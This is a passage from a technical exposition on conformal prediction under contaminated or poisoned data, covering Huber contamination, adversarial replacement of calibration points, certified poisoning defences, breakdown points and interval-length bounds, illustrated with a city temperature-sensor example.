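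The cruder level α − ε also selects rank 951. This level is stricter than Huber contamination requires, but an adaptive adversary makes it necessary. Huber's correction selects rank 906, which would leave coverage at 85.5% under the worst attack. The drawback of the stricter rank is that clean coverage is 95% when nobody attacks, instead of the 90% that the analyst asked for.

Replacing a record combines adding a false one and deleting a genuine one, and separating these steps helps show where the adversary's advantage comes from. The table gives the lowest clean coverage of nominal 90% intervals that start from 1,000 clean calibration points. The procedure recalculates its rank when the number of records changes. All the false records have an error of zero.

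| What the adversary does | Rank used | Clean score that sets the margin | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 901 of 1,000 | rank 901 | 90.0% |
| adds 50 false records | 946 of 1,050 | rank 896 | 89.5% |
| replaces 50 points without seeing the data | 901 of 1,000 | about rank 896 | 89.5% |
| deletes the 50 largest errors | 856 of 950 | rank 856 | 85.5% |
| replaces the 50 largest errors | 901 of 1,000 | rank 851 | 85.0% |

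Nearly all the damage comes from deletion. In a clean calibration set, 99 errors lie above the margin, and these keep the interval wide. Blind replacement removes about five of them, because roughly one point in ten has such a large error. The adaptive adversary removes 50. Adding false records without deleting any lowers coverage by only half a percentage point, even if the adversary chooses their values to do the most harm.

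The contrast is sharper at higher target coverage. An adversary who replaces 10 of 1,000 points can double the miss rate of a 99% interval, from 1% to 2%. Huber contamination at the same 1% rate raises the miss rate from 1% to at most 1.01%.

### Certified defences against poisoning

Machine-learning researchers use "poisoning" to mean the deliberate corruption of training or calibration data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced poisoning attacks that treat the model as a black box. Most defences are for classification, where the prediction set is a list of labels. They come with certificates, which are proofs that an attack within stated limits can do no more than a stated amount of harm.

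Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) proposed an early defence for calibration data in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They assume that the adversary has altered at most k calibration points. They consider every calibration set that differs from the observed one in at most k points, and use the most cautious threshold that any of these sets would produce. The clean set is one of them, so the threshold is at least as cautious as the clean set's, and the 1 − α guarantee holds.

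If the altered scores can take any value, this calculation gives rank r + k again. If the possible changes are limited, the threshold may move by less than k ranks. For example, flipping a label can only change a point's score to the score of another label for the same image. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a standard solver finishes within a few minutes.

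Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the defence against flipped labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using calibration sets of 100 to 150 points.

| Labels the adversary may flip | Standard method, under attack | Robust method, under attack | Robust method, clean data | Average set size, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
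| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

The robust method maintained its coverage but added about 0.2 labels per set. The drop of 2.5 points after a single flip is surprisingly large, however, because one flip moves the threshold by at most one rank, which changes coverage by no more than one percentage point with 100 calibration points. The rest of the drop probably comes from variation between runs or from random tie-breaking in the scores. The experiment also provides little evidence about heavier corruption, since two labels are at most 2% of a calibration set of this size.

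In a second threat model, the adversary alters the images instead of the labels, but only within a fixed distance of the originals. Zargarbashi and colleagues average each score over many noisy copies of the image, so that a small change to the image changes the average only slightly. Under this model, protection is possible even if the adversary changes every calibration point, which is not the case under Huber's model or with the rank argument. At a radius of 0.12, sets averaged 1.84 labels when the adversary could alter three images and 3.17 when it could alter all of them. At a radius of 0.25, protection against changes to all the images raised the average to 7.32 labels and coverage to 99.6%.

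These guarantees concern average coverage. A doctor may also want to know whether an attacker could have changed the prediction set for one particular patient. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, certify individual sets. They call a set coverage reliable if no permitted attack can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no permitted attack can add one. The adversary may insert data points, delete them or flip their labels, with separate limits on the number of alterations to the training and calibration data. Changing an image counts as two alterations, a deletion and an insertion.

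The method divides the data into separate parts and takes votes:

1. Assign each training image to one of several parts, using a number computed from the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. Inserting or deleting an image then affects only one part.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part. The score of a label depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it.
3. Divide the calibration data in the same way and compute a separate prediction set from each part.
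4. Report the labels that appear in sufficiently many of these sets.

With 22 calibration parts and α = 0.1, their rule includes a label in the final set only if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Each altered calibration point can change at most one of these sets. A label that appears in all 22 therefore remains in the final set after any four alterations, but no label is guaranteed to remain after five. Adding a label that appears in only two of the sets is much harder, because it takes at least 16 alterations.

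The results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Scholten and Günnemann used 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing. With the calibration images split into 22 parts and an ordinary classifier, coverage was 90.2% and sets averaged 0.94 labels, so some were empty. Over 93% of the sets were coverage reliable against four altered calibration points, and over 87% were size reliable against 15.

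Training data was much harder to protect. With 100 training parts, each classifier learned from about one hundredth of the data, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels. Even so, only a little over 34% of the sets were certified against an adversary who could alter four of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When the adversary could alter three training and three calibration points, just over 31% of the sets were certified as coverage reliable. Contamination of 5%, which is ordinary in Huber's setting, is far beyond these limits.

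These certificates give information about individual cases, but the simple rank argument gives a stronger guarantee for average coverage. It shows that four replacements among 1,000 calibration points can lower the coverage of standard 90% intervals only to 897/1,001, or 89.6%. The certificates alone guarantee only that coverage stays above about 83%, because the adversary might remove the true label from each of the 7% of sets without a certificate.

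Scholten and Günnemann also state that their voted sets keep 1 − α coverage on clean data, but the proof has a gap. It treats the 22 separate sets as independent trials, each with a 90% chance of containing the true label. But all 22 are built for the same test point, and if that point is unusually difficult, its true label tends to be missing from many of them at once. If each part has 49 calibration points and each separate set has exactly 90% coverage, the true label is in at least 18 of the 22 sets only about 87% of the time, less often than the proof implies. The measured coverage of 90.2% does not conflict with this, since rounding in parts of about 45 points makes each separate set cover more than 90%. The certificates are unaffected because they do not rely on independence.

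EnCP, a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, also uses partitions and votes. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a defence against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration samples. Like the other certified methods, it changes the conformal procedure, whereas Huber's correction changes only the level.

Such certificates are weak against training attacks partly because they discount a classifier entirely once one of its training points may have changed, although a single flipped label often leaves its predictions unchanged. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider the resulting guarantees overly conservative and examine the individual classifiers instead. For neural networks of infinite width, an idealisation that makes training mathematically tractable, they derive an exact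 certificate against flipped labels that can be computed for common image benchmarks. The certificate applies to single predicted labels, so using it for prediction sets would require a further step that also accounts for the calibration threshold.

### When Huber's model fits a security threat

Huber's model describes reasonably well an attacker who can contribute data but cannot see, select or delete other people's data. Suppose the city also accepts readings from private weather stations, and an attacker registers some of them. He can report whatever he likes and coordinate the reports across his stations. As long as the number of calibration records he controls has a known maximum, and the honest records are still a fair sample of honest readings, the lower limit on coverage is the same as for random faults, even if his reports are not random.

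The model is too weak once the attacker can influence which honest readings stay in the data. An employee who can edit the database can do this, and so can an outsider who can disable stations, even if he cannot see any errors. If he knows that forecasts are worst in the city centre, he can disable the stations there and remove mostly large errors. The official should then count the records the attacker could have suppressed or overwritten and raise the rank by that number.

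Poisoned training data normally cannot lower average coverage, because a worse model makes larger calibration errors, which widen the margin. Scholten and Günnemann point out that this protection fails if the attacker knows the calibration set and can shape the training data accordingly. The attacker may then produce a model that performs well on the calibration points and badly on everything else, so the calibration errors and the margin would both be small. Neither Huber's correction nor a higher rank repairs this, since both assume that the scores of clean calibration points and clean test points come from the same distribution. The city can prevent this attack by collecting the calibration data after training has finished.

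Some attacks alter every record slightly. If someone shifts all calibration readings by up to 0.1 degrees, every point is corrupted, so a limit on the number of corrupted points doesn't help. But the margin moves by at most 0.1 degrees, so adding 0.1 degrees to it restores the guarantee.

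## Interval length and the breakdown point

An interval can have valid coverage and still be too wide to be useful. The whole number line, for example, covers every outcome. Suppose 15% of the city's calibration readings come from sensors that read 1,000 degrees too high. About 150 of 1,000 calibration errors are then close to 1,000, including the score of rank 901, so every forecast gets a margin of about 1,000 degrees. The intervals cover every reading from a working sensor, but the official learns nothing from them about tomorrow's temperature.

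Zhang and colleagues measure this damage by comparing the interval's length with the length it would have with unlimited clean data. Working sensors have normal errors with a standard deviation of one degree, so their clean 90% interval is 3.29 degrees long.

### How far contamination can move the margin

With a large calibration set, the margin q is the value at which the contaminated score distribution reaches 1 − α:

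(1 − ε)F_P(q) + εF_Q(q) = 1 − α.

F_Q(q), the share of contaminated scores that are at most q, is unknown, but it must lie between zero and one. Setting it to one and then to zero gives the two limits

(1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ F_P(q) ≤ (1 − α)/(1 − ε).

The margin therefore lies between the clean quantiles at these two levels. F_P(q) is also the clean coverage, so the levels are the same coverage limits as before. The clean distribution determines how many degrees each level corresponds to.

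For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the levels are 0.8947 and 0.9474. The absolute value of a normal error is below 1.62 degrees with the first probability and below 1.94 degrees with the second, so the interval can be as short as 3.24 degrees or as long as 3.88. The table repeats the calculation for other contamination fractions.

| Contamination fraction ε | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Clean coverage of the longest |
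|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.38 | 90.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.24 | 3.88 | 94.7% |
| 0.09 | 3.20 | 5.09 | 98.9% |
| 0.099 | 3.19 | 6.52 | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 3.19 | unlimited | 100% |

Contamination can lengthen the interval far more than it can shorten it. For small ε, this follows from the influence function, the rate at which a statistic changes when a little contamination is added at a single value. Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *When large n is not enough*, give the standard formula for a quantile. If f is the density at the p-th quantile, contamination above that point raises the quantile at rate p/f, and contamination below lowers it at rate (1−p)/f. For a 90% interval, the upward rate is nine times the downward rate. The absolute error of a working sensor has density 0.206 at the margin, so 1% contamination can add about 0.044 degrees to the margin or remove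 about 0.005. At 5%, this approximation gives an increase in length of 0.44 degrees, less than the true 0.59, because the density falls as the margin grows.

Zhang and colleagues show that the shortest and longest intervals each occur when all the contamination is at a single score. The interval is shortest when that score is zero and longest when it is anywhere above the upper limit for q. With ε = 0.05, that limit is 1.94 degrees, so sensors that always read 3 degrees above the forecast lengthen the interval as much as sensors that read 3,000 degrees above it. Below the breakdown point, the margin depends on how many faulty scores lie above it but not on how far above it they lie.

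### Why the breakdown point is α

The breakdown point is the contamination fraction at which the worst-case interval becomes infinitely long. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) similarly defines an estimator's breakdown point as the smallest corruption level at which its maximum bias is infinite. For split conformal intervals, the upper level (1−α)/(1−ε) reaches one when ε = α. The quantile at level one is infinite if clean errors have no upper limit. If they have a limit, the worst-case margin stays below it until ε exceeds α and is then unbounded.

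Counting the scores gives the same answer. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the margin is the score of rank 901, so 99 scores lie above it. If 99 faulty scores are huge, the margin is still a clean score, but with 100 it is the smallest of the huge scores, and the fault determines the interval's length.

The number of faulty scores is random in Huber's model, so a finite calibration set can break down before ε reaches α. At ε = 0.09, a set of 1,000 scores contains 90 contaminated ones on average, but it contains 100 or more about 15% of the time. At ε = 0.05, the probability of 100 or more is roughly one in 12 billion. Because this probability is positive for every ε above zero and scores from Q can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case average length is infinite for every such ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the length with high probability instead of on average.

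The breakdown point is much higher for contamination that makes scores smaller. If all faulty scores are zero, the margin falls to zero only when they make up a fraction 1 − α of the data, or 90% here.

A total variation ball is a weaker assumption than Huber's model, because it only requires that the contaminated law differ from P by at most ε in the probability of any event. The breakdown point is still α, but the interval can shrink more. The margin lies between the clean quantiles at levels 1 − α − ε and 1 − α + ε. For ε = 0.05, the interval is between 2.88 and 3.92 degrees long, compared with 3.24 to 3.88 in Huber's model.

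The breakdown point does not measure how badly intervals deteriorate before it is reached. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) criticise the classical concept as too pessimistic and propose measuring the fraction of observations that must change to move a statistic by a given finite amount. They develop the idea for M-estimators, the class that includes Huber's estimator of the centre, and for related tests, but it applies naturally to interval length. The table gives the contamination fraction at which the worst-case 90% interval reaches a given length, calculated from the quantile limits above. The last column uses Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that the mean is undefined.

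| Increase in length | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| unlimited | 10% | 10% |

With normal errors, the prediction interval stays less than twice its uncontaminated length until the contamination fraction is just below the breakdown point. With Cauchy errors, contamination at half the breakdown point nearly doubles the length. An analyst who expects 5% contamination should therefore consider how heavy the error tails are as well as α.

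### What the coverage correction does to the limit

Calibrating at the stricter level α(1−ε) guarantees clean coverage of 1 − α, but it leaves fewer scores above the margin, so less contamination is needed to break the interval. The following limit is a derivation from the formulas above, not a result that Zhang and colleagues state. Replacing α by α(1−ε) in the upper level gives

(1 − α(1−ε))/(1 − ε),

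which reaches one when ε = α(1−ε), or

ε = α/(1 + α).

For 90% intervals, the correction lowers the breakdown point from 0.1 to about 0.091. At ε = 0.05, the correction adds little to the maximum length, and the corrected interval is between 3.29 and 3.97 degrees long. At ε = 0.09, it raises the maximum from 5.09 to 6.53 degrees.

No other interval method can avoid this limit and still guarantee clean coverage for every P and Q. Suppose that ε is 0.095 and that 9.5% of the calibration errors equal some huge value M. These errors may all be faults, or they may all be genuine, with the faults lying among the ordinary errors. In the second case, the clean law produces M with probability 0.095/0.905, or 10.5%, so an interval that never reached M would have less than 90% coverage. Collecting more data would not show which case holds. The same ambiguity arises whenever ε/(1−ε) > α, or equivalently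 ε > α/(1+α).

Protecting coverage against more contamination lowers the interval's breakdown point. To guard against an adversary who can replace 50 of 1,000 calibration points, the analyst must use the score of rank 951, which leaves only 49 scores above it. The adversary can then make the interval as long as he likes by replacing 50 points with huge errors instead of small ones. In large samples, this rule is equivalent to calibrating at α − ε, and its breakdown point is α/2.

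### Contaminated training data

Training contamination affects interval length by distorting the model. Sensors that read 20 degrees too high raised the city's predictions by one degree when they supplied 5% of the training data. If they had read 2,000 degrees too high, predictions would have risen by 100 degrees, and clean calibration data would have produced margins of about 100 degrees. Coverage would have remained at 90%. With least squares, a large enough fault can make the intervals arbitrarily long however small the contaminated fraction, so the breakdown point for training contamination is zero.

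To exclude such cases, Zhang and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing any k of the n training points changes each prediction by at most Lk/n, for a fixed constant L. Median regression with a ridge penalty, which penalises large coefficients, satisfies this condition. It fits the coefficients by minimising half the average absolute error plus λ/2 times the sum of their squares. A training outcome's effect on the coefficients depends on whether it lies above or below the prediction, not on how far away it is. If every input vector has length at most B, then L = B²/λ. A stronger penalty makes the model more stable but may worsen its fit.

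Write ε₁ and n₁ for the contamination fraction and size of the training set, and ε₂ and n₂ for those of the calibration set. The argument for the training side has three steps:

1. Start with a clean training set and replace each point with a draw from the contaminating law with probability ε₁. Let K be the number of replacements.
2. By stability, no prediction changes by more than LK/n₁, so no calibration error changes by more than that amount.
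3. If every score changes by at most c, the score of any given rank also changes by at most c. The margin therefore changes by at most LK/n₁.

Adding the other sources of error gives the joint bound. When ε₂ is below α, α is below one half and the samples are large enough, the interval's length differs from the clean length by at most

2η + 2L(ε₁ + √(ln n₁/n₁)) + [2/((1−ε₂)r)] × (√(ln(2/γ)/(2n₂)) + 2/n₂ + ε₂(1−α)).

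The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ, apart from two further failure probabilities that vanish as the training set grows. It holds for all contaminating laws at once. Its terms have the following meanings:

- η is the error of a model trained on clean data, compared with the model that the same algorithm would produce from unlimited clean data.
- Lε₁ is the effect of the expected number of contaminated training points, and L√(ln n₁/n₁) allows for a larger number than expected.
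- r is the smallest density of the clean scores between the two limits for q. Dividing by r converts a change in probability into a change in degrees. Where scores are sparse, the margin has to move a long way to take in another 1% of them.
- The two terms with n₂ allow for chance variation in the calibration scores and for rounding the rank.
- ε₂(1−α) is the shift caused by calibration contamination. It does not shrink as the samples grow, and neither does Lε₁.

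For normal errors and ε₂ = 0.05, r is 0.122 and the calibration contamination term is 0.78 degrees, while the exact worst-case increase is 0.59 degrees. With 5,000 calibration points and γ = 0.05, chance variation and rounding add 0.34 degrees. The bound becomes much looser near breakdown because it applies the smallest density to the whole range. At ε₂ = 0.09, the contamination term is 5.7 degrees and the exact worst-case increase is 1.8 degrees. At ε₂ = 0.099, they are about 50 and 3.2 degrees. The exact quantile limits are therefore more useful for planning whenever the analyst can estimate the clean error distribution.

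The training term can be looser still. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiments, λ is 0.1 and the squared length of the input vector reaches 31, so the formula gives L = 310. At 5% training contamination, the term 2Lε₁ alone is 31, while the clean interval length is a little over 3. The bound describes how the error grows with contamination and sample size, but in this design it is too large to be informative.

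Similar bounds hold for two other scores. Conformalized quantile regression, or CQR, predicts a lower and an upper quantile and scores an outcome by how far it lies outside that band. Training contamination can change both the band and the margin added to it, so the training error appears twice in the bound. The adaptive score divides the absolute error by a predicted spread, and its bound holds only if the predicted spread never falls below some positive minimum.

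### How tight the joint bound is

To test whether a better analysis could remove any of these terms, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simple model. Each outcome is an unknown constant θ plus noise of known distribution, and the analyst estimates θ from the training data. For any estimator, there are a value of θ and contaminating laws for which the length is wrong by at least a constant multiple of

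L*(n₁^(−1/2) + ε₁) + (n₂^(−1/2) + ε₂)/r*

with a probability that does not vanish as the samples grow. L* describes how hard it is to distinguish nearby values of θ, and r* is the density of the scores near the margin.

The training part of the proof again relies on contamination making two values of θ indistinguishable. If their clean laws are similar enough, suitable contamination makes their contaminated laws identical. An estimator then has the same distribution under both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

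The lower bound has the same form as the joint bound, but it applies only to ordinary split conformal prediction with absolute errors and estimators confined to a short known range around θ. Its terms may come from different contaminating laws. The two bounds match only if the learner's constant L is comparable to L* and its clean error shrinks like n₁^(−1/2). Zhang and colleagues construct such a learner for this model, but they do not claim the same rate for every stable learner or for the neural networks in their experiments.

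The noise must also be asymmetric. With symmetric noise, a small error in the centre moves one end of the interval towards the denser part of the distribution and the other end away from it, so the coverage lost at the first end is nearly offset by the coverage gained at the second. For normal errors, predictions that are all 0.1 degrees too high increase the margin by only about 0.008 degrees, but the joint bound allows for an increase of 0.1 degrees. With asymmetric noise, the margin changes in proportion to the prediction error.

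### A bound that depends on the size of the fault

Clarkson and colleagues bound the change in the average margin using the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that probability must move to turn one score distribution into the other. For calibration contamination, the change is at most

ε × C × W,

where C depends on n and on the rank of the score that sets the margin. For 1,000 calibration points and 90% intervals, C is about 42.

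For the sensors that read 20 degrees too high, W is 19.2 degrees. With ε = 0.05, the bound allows the margin to change by about 40 degrees, although the margin grows by only 0.29 degrees. Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons the bound can be so loose. First, W has no upper limit, even though below breakdown the size of a fault does not matter once the fault exceeds the margin. Second, C grows like the square root of n, so with 100,000 calibration points the bound would allow a change of 400 degrees. Some dependence on the size of the fault is unavoidable, however, because the bound concerns the average margin, which has no finite worst case.

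The Wasserstein bound works better when the contamination is mild. If 5% of readings come from newer sensors with a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees, W is 0.08, and with 1,000 calibration points the bound limits the change in the average margin to 0.17 degrees. The quantile limits use no information about Q, so they still allow an increase of 0.29 degrees. Above about 3,000 calibration points, C grows large enough that the quantile limits become tighter than the Wasserstein bound.

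### Experiments on synthetic and real data

Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiments used the same design as their coverage simulations, with 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration points. In these experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They fitted a ridge-penalised median regression. Every contaminated observation had the same inputs, at one corner of the input range, and an outcome of −80.

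When only the training data were contaminated, the length error increased steadily. The largest change in any test prediction, measured separately, grew nearly linearly with the contamination fraction. The slope was 56, so 5% contamination moved some prediction by about 2.8. This is less than a fifth of the theoretical L of 310, but it reflects only one fault and does not estimate the worst case.

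Contaminating only the calibration set had a modest effect on interval length until ε₂ approached 0.1, where the length rose sharply. When both sets were contaminated, the effects compounded. Lengths remained finite even above ε₂ = 0.1 because the faulty outcome was fixed at −80, and an infinite length would require faults of unlimited size.

The average length began to rise slightly before ε₂ = 0.1, as expected with a random number of faults. With 5,000 calibration points, the interval breaks down when at least 500 scores are faulty. At ε₂ = 0.095 there are 475 faulty scores on average, but about 12% of calibration sets contain at least 500. In those sets the margin jumps to around 80 and the interval length to around 160, which adds almost 20 to the average length. The early rise disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced exactly the intended fraction of points.

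They also used four real data sets, with neural networks as the models and equal numbers of training and calibration points: Abalone (1,670 of each), California Housing (8,256), CPU Small (3,276) and YearPredictionMSD (5,000). The training data stayed clean. Up to 11% of the calibration data came from one of four less extreme kinds of contamination, each at four levels of severity:

- a constant added to the outcome
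- normal noise with a larger standard deviation
- heavy-tailed noise
- shifted inputs combined with noise that varied with the inputs

Length errors generally grew with the fraction and severity of contamination, and in several settings they rose sharply near a fraction of 0.1. Over most of the range below breakdown, all four kinds of contamination caused smaller errors than a reference fault that gave every contaminated point a score of 200. Of the four, adding a constant produced the largest errors for every data set and score.

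The quantile calculation explains this ranking. Adding a large constant moves nearly every contaminated score above the margin, which is enough to produce the worst case. Noise with a larger spread leaves some contaminated errors small. For normal errors and ε = 0.09, noise with 15 times the standard deviation lengthens the interval from 3.29 to 4.55, while adding a constant of 10 lengthens it to the maximum of 5.09.

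The gap between the four kinds of contamination and the reference fault is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues constructed the reference curve. The curve shows the mean length error plus one standard deviation, and near ε₂ = 0.1 a few broken-down calibration sets dominate both. On Abalone, about 8% of calibration sets contain enough faults to break down at ε₂ = 0.09, and each gives a margin of about 200 in standardised units. The curve there lies far above the worst case for a large calibration set, which makes the other faults look milder than they are.

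## Contamination in the data met after deployment

Calibration data are often checked more carefully than the data that arrive later. The city's technicians may inspect every sensor before the calibration period and then leave the network alone for years, while one sensor in twenty starts to read 20 degrees too high. The calibration data come from the clean law P, but new records come from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. The official, who wants to predict readings from working sensors, still gets 90% coverage, but the engineer, who wants to predict every record, gets less.

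### The lower limit on coverage and its correction

With probability 1 − ε the next record comes from P, and by the rank argument the interval then covers it with probability at least 1 − α. With probability ε it comes from Q, and the interval may then miss it every time. Hence

coverage of the next record ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α).

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the lower limit on coverage is 85.5%. The engineer's intervals have this coverage when damaged sensors read 20 degrees too high. If the damaged sensors instead went silent and the software filled the gaps with forecasts, the intervals would contain all the faulty records, and coverage would be 90.5%.

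To guarantee coverage of 1 − α for every kind of fault, the engineer needs clean coverage of (1−α)/(1−ε), which is 0.947 here. With 1,000 calibration points, the engineer uses the score of rank 949 instead of 901, and the margin grows from 1.64 to 1.94 degrees. With a large calibration set, the corrected interval is as long as the longest one that the same fraction of faulty calibration data can produce. Here, however, the engineer has to add the extra length deliberately.

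The table gives the limit and the correction for 90% intervals. The last column shows the smallest calibration set for which the corrected interval is finite.

| Contamination fraction ε | Lowest coverage without correction | Clean coverage needed | Calibration points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 94.7% | 18 |
| 0.09 | 81.9% | 98.9% | 90 |
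| 0.099 | 81.1% | 99.9% | 900 |
| 0.10 | 81.0% | 100% | no number is enough |

An interval that misses every outcome from Q has coverage of at most 1 − ε. At ε = α, such an interval must cover every clean outcome to reach 1 − α, and how large those outcomes can be cannot be determined from a finite calibration set. When ε exceeds α, the interval must also cover some outcomes from Q. Since these may lie anywhere, any method must return the whole number line or, in classification, the set of all labels to guarantee coverage.

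An engineer who uses the intervals to detect damaged sensors has no reason to apply the correction, because the intervals are supposed to miss those sensors' readings.

### Why a total variation ball gives almost the same answer

Suppose instead that new records come from any law R within total variation distance ε of P. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε, or 85%, the same limit as for contaminated calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this by holding the calibration set fixed, comparing coverage under the two laws and then averaging over calibration sets. It also gives a bound for a single calibration set of c points: with probability at least 1 − γ, coverage is no lower than

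1 − α − ε − √(ln(2/γ)/(2c)).

For 1,000 points and γ = 0.05, the last term is 4.3 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage drops to 80.7%.

The two models differ by only half a percentage point here, compared with the 4.5 points in the table when the contamination is in the calibration data, for ε = 0.05 and a large calibration set.

| Contaminated data | Lowest coverage, Huber's model | Lowest coverage, total variation ball |
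|---|---|---|
| Calibration data only | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Test data only | 85.5% | 85.0% |

The difference arises because Huber's model removes the same fraction of every event's probability, whereas a total variation ball can remove the whole amount from a single event.

Contamination in the test data lowers coverage most when it moves probability from inside the interval to outside it. Under Huber's model, with a 90% interval and 5% contamination, 90% of the removed probability comes from inside the interval and the other 10% from outcomes the interval would have missed anyway. Coverage therefore falls by at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points. A total variation ball allows all of the removed probability to come from inside the interval, so coverage can fall by 5 points. Sensors that failed only in mild weather, when forecasts are accurate, could cause this larger loss.

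When the calibration data are contaminated, the loss of coverage comes instead from removing large errors, which account for only about a tenth of the probability removed under Huber's model. The difference between test and calibration contamination is greater for 99% intervals. Under Huber's model, coverage can then fall by 4.95 percentage points when the test data are contaminated, but by only 0.05 when the calibration data are. Under the total variation ball, it can fall by 5 points in either case.

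The multiplicative bound that Barber and colleagues proved for contaminated calibration data does not help the engineer. It requires the calibration distribution to be a mixture made up mostly of the test distribution, and here the reverse is true. The test data include errors near 20 degrees, which almost never occur among working sensors, so the one-sided mixture distance is practically 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

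Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that total variation is a weak indicator of lost coverage because it does not show how the loss changes with α. Suppose ageing raises the standard deviation of every sensor's errors from 1 to 1.1 degrees. The total variation distance is 0.046, so the bound allows a loss of 4.6 points at every coverage level. The actual loss is 3.5 points for 90% intervals and 0.9 points for 99% intervals.

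### When calibration and test data are both contaminated

The engineer keeps 90% coverage when calibration and test points come from the same mixture, but can lose it if the faults change between the two. Suppose that damaged sensors went silent during calibration, so that the software filled in forecasts, and that a later software update makes them report readings 20 degrees too high. The zero errors in the calibration set lower clean coverage to 1 − α/(1−ε), and the intervals then miss all the faulty test readings. Multiplying the two effects gives

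(1 − ε) × (1 − α/(1−ε)) = 1 − α − ε,

or 85% with 5% contamination in each data set. To restore 1 − α, the engineer must calibrate at the level α − ε. This rule is far too strict when only the calibration data are contaminated, but it is exactly right when both data sets are contaminated at the same rate by unrelated faults.

Even with a shared mixture, the guarantee applies only to all records taken together, as Clarkson and colleagues point out. The multiplicative bound came from setting m_Q to zero in the inequality (1 − ε)m_P + εm_Q ≤ α, where m_P and m_Q are the probabilities of missing an outcome from P and from Q. Setting m_P to zero instead gives m_Q ≤ α/ε. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this upper bound is 2, which does not restrict a probability. The intervals may therefore miss every outcome from a minority that makes up less than α of the data. With α = 0.1, guaranteed coverage is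 50% for a group that makes up 20% of the data and 80% for one that makes up half.

In some applications the observations from Q are genuine and important. Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay, and 5% of them have a rare disease and stay much longer than the rest. The hospital's 90% intervals could miss every one of these patients while covering 94.7% of the others. Overall coverage would be about 90%, and a larger calibration set would not change this.

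A hospital that can identify these patients in advance can calibrate their intervals separately. Otherwise it can run the procedure at the level αε, or 0.005, which ensures that m_Q is at most α but makes the intervals wider. In the sensor network, the margin would grow from 1.94 to more than 21 degrees because it would have to include 90% of the readings from damaged sensors.

### Limits on the density ratio

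Huber's model is one way to describe the possible laws of future data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use an f-divergence, which measures how far the ratio of two densities departs from one. For a test law R,

D_f(R‖P) = the average of f(R/P) under P,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t−1)² gives the χ² divergence. An f-divergence ball contains every R whose divergence from P is at most a chosen radius ρ.

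Their method reduces the problem to a single number:

1. Replacing each data point with its score cannot increase the divergence. A shift of at most ρ in the data is therefore a shift of at most ρ in the scores.
2. Take a margin that covers an outcome from P with probability β and one from R with probability z. Keeping only the information on whether the interval covers the outcome cannot increase the divergence either, so βf(z/β) + (1−β)f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ.
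3. Let g(β) be the smallest z that satisfies this condition. It is the worst-case coverage.
4. Choose β so that g(β) = 1 − α, and calibrate at that level instead of 1 − α.

The new level depends on f, ρ and α but not on P. For the χ² divergence, g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1−β)), or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.01, the worst-case coverage of a nominal 90% interval is 85.8%, and calibrating at 93.5% restores it to 90%. (Cauchois and colleagues print this formula next to f(t) = (t−1)², but the factor of 2 is correct only for the version with ½.)

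The other models lead to the same procedure with a different g. For Huber contamination of the test data, g(β) = (1−ε)β. For a total variation ball, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives g(β) = max(0, β − ε), where ε is the ball's radius.

The models differ in which shifts they allow. Huber's model requires the ratio R/P to be at least 1 − ε everywhere but sets no upper limit. Cauchois and colleagues require f to grow faster than linearly, so large ratios increase the divergence disproportionately. A test distribution that gives any probability to outcomes impossible under P is then infinitely far from P.

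In the sensor network, normal errors can in principle reach 20 degrees, but so rarely that a χ² ball would need a radius above 10^170 to include the contaminated distribution. The resulting intervals would be useless, even though the actual faults reduce coverage by only 4.5 points. An f-divergence ball is better suited to changes in the proportions of cases already in the calibration data, such as a hospital admitting more elderly patients.

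The analyst must also choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data might differ from the calibration data as much as parts of the calibration data differ from one another. They search for large regions of the input space where coverage is poor and choose ρ so that the sets reach the target coverage there. They describe this as a heuristic.

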